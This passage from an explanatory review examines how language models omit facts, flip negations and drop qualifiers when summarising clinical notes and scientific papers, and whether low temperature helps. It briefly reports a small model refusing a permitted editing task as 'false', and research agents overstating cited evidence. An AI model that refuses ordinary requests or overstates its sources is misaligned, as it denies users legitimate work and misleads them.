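The style rules required the model to be highly detailed, keep any quantities and include every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever. The final structured version used similar rules. Extracting the facts first roughly doubled the major omissions and raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. If the first step misses a fact, the second step can't add it to the note without going back to the transcript.

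The first structured version had 61 major omissions even at temperature zero, and a better prompt removed them all. This suggests that GPT-4 could have included those facts but gave a higher probability to notes without them. However, the result comes from only 25 notes, and the team compared its prompts on the same consultations it used to improve them, so the final prompt might do less well on new ones. The prompt with the detailed style rules also produced fewer omissions than the original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the new ones were minor.

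People leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. GPT-4's average of 3.8 omissions is close to that, although different people did the counting.

### Emergency department summaries

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested models on written notes instead of conversations. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 turn doctors' notes from each of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, into a discharge summary at temperature zero. They instructed the models not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary section by section and agreed about omissions 91.9% of the time before discussing their differences.

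| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (the note gives a different value) | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination (the note gives no value) | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements but hardly better at including relevant information, and the three-point difference in omissions could easily be chance. Length alone doesn't explain the omissions, because GPT-3.5's summaries were much longer (a median of 370 words against 235) and left out relevant information about as often.

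The 47% is a share of summaries, while the 3.45% that Asgari and colleagues reported is a share of sentences, so the two aren't directly comparable. The notes in their study averaged 3.8 omissions each, so most of them probably had at least one.

GPT-4's summaries most often omitted abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur, which were missing 13 times. Scan results were missing eight times, and symptoms and details of treatment seven times each. One summary did not mention a concern that the patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol.

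A senior emergency doctor rated how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, whereas Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations more harmful. Part of the difference may arise because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of the hallucinations were guesses at the missing details. Most of the errors were harmless or nearly so. Only three scored 4 or higher, which means potential for permanent harm. Two of these omitted a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement, respectively. The third was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

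Few researchers have studied such risks. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, a review of 30 studies found only one that analysed the danger to patients. Omissions also affect tools that hospitals are trying out. TechTarget reports that researchers who evaluated a tool for writing discharge summaries called its high omission rate the biggest remaining obstacle.

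### Notes that the model never reads

In the studies so far, the model had the whole source in its prompt. A patient's full hospital record can be too long for that, so a tool may select some of the notes before the model starts writing. No decoder setting can recover an allergy recorded only in a note that the tool didn't select.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, an AI summary tool, in the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This shows how much of the selection can happen before decoding, though 5.8% doesn't give an omission rate, since many of the unused notes may have been repetitive or irrelevant.

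The researchers also built a program that split the summaries into single facts and compared each with the record. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. In a test on only five summaries, doctors agreed with the program on 96.95% of the facts.

Clinicians sometimes had the tool regenerate a summary. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning. Nearly all the pairs with different wording therefore also differed in content, so a doctor who read only one version could have missed something in the other. Randomness in the decoder could explain this, but so could a different selection of notes or new notes added between the two requests.

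### The same omission in sample after sample

Sampling several summaries of the same source can suggest whether an omission would survive greedy decoding, without running it. An omission that occurs in one summary out of ten probably comes from the decoding, while one that occurs in nearly every summary probably comes from the model and would survive greedy decoding.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, collected this kind of evidence while studying something else. They used two short animated videos of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The videos are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both videos five times, asking for a factual, neutral account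 of at least 300 words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details.

Leaving out the collision was probably the most likely outcome for these models, in which case removing the randomness would make the omission more consistent. It occurred in 19 of 20 summaries, so three of the four combinations of model and video must have produced it five times out of five. A model that left out the collision in only 30% of its summaries would do so in all five about once in 400 tries. A length limit can't explain the omission, because the prompt set a minimum length and no maximum.

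The inference isn't certain, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most common outcome among samples. The test also covered only two similar videos, two models and one prompt. The researchers used consumer systems at their default settings and ran no comparison at temperature zero.

The biggest limitation is that the sources were videos, so the models may have failed to see the collision rather than left it out of their summaries. One summary even stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives examples of models that described real collisions as near-misses, possibly because they received too many frames to find the moment of impact. A model would be much less likely to miss a collision described in a written accident report. The experiment is therefore better evidence that errors can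 recur across samples than that models leave central events out of summaries of text.

Readers may not notice that a summary is wrong, even if they saw the event themselves. In the second part of the study, 331 people watched one of the videos and read a summary of it one or two days later. Those who read an accurate summary remembered the type of road sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary did not protect them. The researchers had edited the summaries to swap the signs, so the experiment tested a false detail rather than an omission. People who read a summary that left out the collision might still remember it well.

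### Omissions at different temperatures

Most of the evidence that omissions persist at temperature zero comes from omission rates measured only at that setting. Asgari and colleagues and Williams and colleagues show that omissions are common at temperature zero, but neither team ran the same documents at a higher temperature, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 would have left out more or less at a temperature of 1.

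The closest comparisons come from ratings of how informative a summary is. Wan and colleagues tested older models and found that workers rated greedy summaries well above sampled ones. But when Liu and colleagues tested five recent models, temperature made almost no difference to people's preferences.

Informativeness is only a rough substitute for a count of missing facts. A summary packed with minor details might seem informative to someone who doesn't know that it omits the patient's allergy. Indukuri and Agrawal counted missing bullet points in their résumé test, but combined them with fabricated skills and altered job titles in a single total. A low temperature could have reduced one kind of error and increased another without changing that total.

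## Do flipped negations and lost qualifiers survive deterministic decoding?

If a summary omits a whole fact, its remaining sentences can still be true to the source, but omitting only "no" or "in this sample" changes what the sentence means.

Suppose a hospital note reads "Fell on left hand. Wrist swollen. X-ray: no evidence of fracture." These summaries of it differ by a few words:

| Summary | Verdict |
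|---|---|
| Swollen wrist after a fall, no evidence of fracture. | Faithful |
| Swollen wrist after a fall, evidence of fracture. | Negation flip |
| Swollen wrist after a fall, no fracture. | Lost qualifier |

Changing "no evidence of fracture" to "no fracture" is an error that is easy to overlook. An X-ray can miss a small break, so the first phrase means only that the X-ray didn't show one, while the second rules a break out.

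### Why the wrong version can be likelier

Medical texts often mention falls, swollen wrists and fractures together, so a model may expect a fracture. Suppose the odds that the model writes "fracture" rather than "no fracture" are 4 to 1 without the X-ray result. If the word "no" in the note divides those odds by 10, they fall to 0.4 to 1. The model then wrongly writes "fracture" 29% of the time at T = 1 and never under greedy decoding. If "no" divides the odds only by 3, the model makes this error 57% of the time at T = 1 and every time under greedy decoding.

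The same weak "no" would be enough if the model started at odds of 1 to 1, which would become 1 to 3. Flips are therefore most likely when the source denies something that is usually true. Readers are also less likely to question those flips, because the false version sounds normal.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gives an example of a model's expectations overriding the text it was given. Researchers asked Llama-2-7B, a small, older model, to delete the negation from sentences. It sometimes refused because the new sentence would be false or incoherent. When they told it to consider only the grammar, it returned the original sentence.

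Qualifiers can disappear in the same way as whole facts, because the model often chooses between adding a phrase such as "over eight weeks" and ending the sentence. Suppose a finding has three qualifiers, and the model has a 70% chance of including each one at T = 1. At T = 0.7 the chance rises to 77%, but all three appear in only 46% of summaries. Greedy decoding always keeps all three. If each chance were 40% at T = 1, greedy decoding would always drop all three.

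### Negation in newer models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when "not" is added to a question. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be acceptable. The questions came from six existing test sets. The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer, counting only questions it had first answered correctly.

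| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Two recent commercial models still fail this test often, and an open model with 27 billion parameters did better than both. Larger models did better within the Gemma family.

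The six open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had given it a higher probability. This matters because low temperature is least able to correct a wrong word that has a high probability.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that "not" mostly weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head, a component that controls how much the model draws on each earlier word, normally gave about 37% of its attention to words like "Spain". That share fell to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly but only to 17.2% when it failed, so in the failures the "not" had an effect, but it was too weak.

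The researchers then retrained Gemma 3 12B, requiring a larger correction where the model had been more confident. On five test sets not used for training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and general ability barely fell. Unlikelihood training, which worked well against marked errors in summaries, changed 89.4% of the answers here, but only 57.7% of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city in place of "Madrid".

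These percentages don't apply to summaries. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an unusual question, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. A summariser usually has to carry over a negation that the source states plainly, which should be easier. Flips still happen in summaries, though. Some of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes GPT-4 wrote at temperature zero were negations.

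### Why checks miss a one-word reversal

The inhaler summaries showed that a word-overlap score can rank a flipped summary above a correct one. In a longer text, the flip barely changes the score. If a 100-word summary differs from the human reference only by lacking the "no" before "evidence of fracture", its ROUGE-1 score is 0.995 out of 1.

Models used to detect hallucinations can also have trouble with negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, took 400 summaries from HaluEval, half of them faulty, and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each so that faithful summaries became unfaithful and vice versa. They checked the edited summaries by hand, then asked four small open models to judge both versions.

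| Detector | Accuracy on the original summaries | Accuracy after adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 51.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 46.3% |

After the change, none of the models did much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. They tended to label negated text as hallucinated whether or not it was. A detector with that bias could reject the faithful "no evidence of fracture", and the bias wouldn't help it catch a summary that had wrongly dropped the "no". Larger models may judge negation better, but this experiment tested none.

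Searching for negation words can't reliably show whether a summary has kept the source's negations. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used such a search to filter out translations that had lost the original sentence's negation. The researchers read the Chinese-to-English translations that the filter had rejected and found that 89.8% expressed the negation through an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". A similar filter for summaries would wrongly reject "the wrist is intact".

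### 4,900 summaries of scientific texts

The largest study of lost qualifiers also provides the best evidence that low temperature makes summaries more faithful. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from a set of 200, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles.

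Two experts classified the conclusions in each text as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one of these kinds of claim:

| Kind of broad claim | Restricted version | Generalised version |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about a whole category | 60% of the patients on the inhaler coughed less. | Patients on the inhaler cough less. |
| Present tense | The inhaler reduced coughing. | The inhaler reduces coughing. |
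| Advice | The inhaler reduced coughing. | Doctors should prescribe the inhaler. |

The examples in the table are invented. A third researcher independently classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two people always agree.

In one of the study's real examples, an abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking specified other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, omitting the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

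A summary can also keep a negation but lose its limits. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns the result of one trial into a general claim.

Across all the models combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The newer models were mostly worse than the older ones. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a generalised conclusion. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the systematic one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

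| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. They calculated this range by subtracting the number of generalised abstracts (20) from the number of generalised summaries. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

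The accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (plausible range 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. Omar and colleagues, however, found that a warning about false details made models less likely to accept them. Warning a model about errors can therefore reduce one kind and increase another.

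Experts' summaries of the full articles, written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

### What "76% less likely" means

Peters and Chin-Yee ran 400 of the abstract summaries at temperature zero and report that generalised conclusions were 76% less likely than at 0.7. The 76% is a reduction in odds, estimated by logistic regression. The coefficient for temperature zero was −1.432, and e^−1.432 is about 0.24, so the odds were about 24% of those at 0.7.

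An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The difference between odds and probability matters most for common events. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, "nearly five times more likely" means that 76% of the models' summaries did, because the 4.85 multiplies the odds. Multiplying the probability by five would give an impossible 200%.

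The table shows how a 76% cut in the odds changes different starting probabilities. The last two starting probabilities are the rates for GPT-4 Turbo on all 200 abstracts and LLaMA 3.3 on the medical ones, both at temperature 0.7 with the simple prompt. The temperature-zero results are calculated, not measured.

| Probability at 0.7 | Odds at 0.7 | Odds at zero | Probability at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
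| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 70.5% | 2.39 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 89% | 8.09 | 1.93 | 66% |

The improvement would be large for a model that generalises half the time, but a model that generalises 89% of the time would still do so in about two-thirds of its summaries.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the odds were probably 50% to 88% lower at temperature zero. The effect is much larger than the one found in experiments on fabrication in newer models, and it supports the common belief about a kind of error that those experiments did not count separately. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important tasks.

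### How far the result reaches

The 400 summaries at temperature zero are less than a tenth of the total, and none summarises a full article. The researchers could set the temperature only on the models they reached through an API, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, Claude 2 and LLaMA 3.3. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, two of the three worst performers, ran only through their chat websites, so the study can't show whether temperature zero would have helped them. The 400 summaries also can't cover much of the range of models, since two models summarising all 200 abstracts once would produce that many.

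Part of the difference may come from the models rather than the temperature. LLaMA 3.3 wrote 300 of the summaries at 0.7, and 258 of those had a generalised conclusion. If it wrote a smaller share of the summaries at zero, the comparison would make temperature zero look better than it is. The regression that pooled all the models did not adjust for which model wrote each summary. A second regression did, and temperature still had a significant effect, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.015, compared with p < 0.001).

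A larger problem is that fewer generalised conclusions do not necessarily mean more faithful summaries, since many abstracts contain such conclusions and a faithful summary may repeat them. The table shows what four older models did at a temperature of 0.7 with the 200 abstracts, 108 of which had a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion | Broader than the abstract | Narrower than the abstract |
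|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 122 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 141 | 41 | 8 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 134 | 43 | 17 |
| Claude 2 | 105 | 10 | 13 |

Claude 2 changed the scope of 23 abstracts, but errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Its total of 105 is therefore close to the 108 abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee record its overall overgeneralisation as zero.

At temperature zero, summaries may have been narrower than their sources more often than they were broader. In the pooled regression, the coefficient for summaries compared with abstracts was 0.693. If the temperature coefficient came from the same regression, the two add up to −0.739, so the odds of a generalised conclusion were about half as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Roughly 36% of the summaries would then have generalised conclusions, compared with 54% of the abstracts. At least 18 in every 100 summaries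 would have to be narrower than their source to produce that difference, and more if any were broader.

A narrower claim is usually still faithful in the strict sense. A source's claim that an inhaler reduces coughing supports the statement that the inhaler reduced coughing in a trial. But the reader loses the broader conclusion that the scientists drew, so some of the improvement may have come with omissions. The paper gives counts of broader and narrower summaries only at temperature 0.7 and for the chat websites, so the number of lost qualifiers that remained at temperature zero is unknown.

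### Is a change of tense an error?

Grawitch argues in his essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study detects changes in wording, not exaggeration. He points out that abstracts are unusually cautious, that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, and that scientists often generalise more in the discussion sections of their papers. In an informal check, he gave the study's article and its three prompts to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. A test on one article can't overturn the study, but models may have changed since the study's last tests in March 2025.

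The counts for the older models give this objection some support. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that shifted from past to present tense. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore seems to have been enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised, and many readers would consider that change harmless. Lowering the temperature may have helped mostly with such small changes, perhaps because the model copied the abstract's verbs more often.

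The objection is much weaker, though, if the only standard is the source, because a summary that widens a claim goes beyond its source even if the broader claim is true. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true. Wording can also affect how readers understand a finding. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), members of the public judged unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to be broader and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. For example, a patient may take "reduces" as a promise where a scientist may read it as shorthand for a trial result.

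### Lost qualifiers in 2026

Newer systems still make claims that are too broad, including on tasks harder than summarising an abstract. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, with scores of 3 or more counted as materially misleading.

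Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of the lost qualifiers may never have reached the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

A model can also drop a caveat that it identifies correctly when asked directly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions that no earlier work had answered. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be open, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, which tended to make the questions sound partly studied. Models were far more reliable when Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, correctly identifying it as studied in 88–100% of ordinary answers.

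Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to lower the temperature doesn't help with GPT-6 Astra, because developers can't lower it. Zyskind had the model make its judgment separately, check each cited paper, and insert the results into an answer with fixed wording. This raised the share of clear statements from 8% to 95%. It works because a program writes the crucial sentence, so the model can't drop the "not".

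### Which error responds to temperature?

There is direct evidence that temperature affects how often summaries lose qualifiers, but no such evidence for flipped negations. The evidence comes from one study of 400 abstract summaries by older models, and it doesn't establish how many qualifiers were still lost at temperature zero.

Flipped negations persist under deterministic decoding, but the evidence doesn't show whether they become less common. Experiments comparing temperatures or decoders, such as those of Roig and of Wan and colleagues, didn't count flips separately. Yoon and colleagues found that models are more likely to ignore a "not" when they are confident, which suggests that low temperature would leave many flips in place. It would still remove flips caused by randomly sampling an unlikely word.

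The same setting could therefore reduce one error and increase the other in a single summary. Suppose a hospital lowers the temperature from 1 to zero, and its model has a 70% chance of keeping each qualifier but a 57% chance of reporting "no evidence of fracture" as a fracture. At zero, the model would keep the qualifiers every time, but it would also report the false fracture every time.
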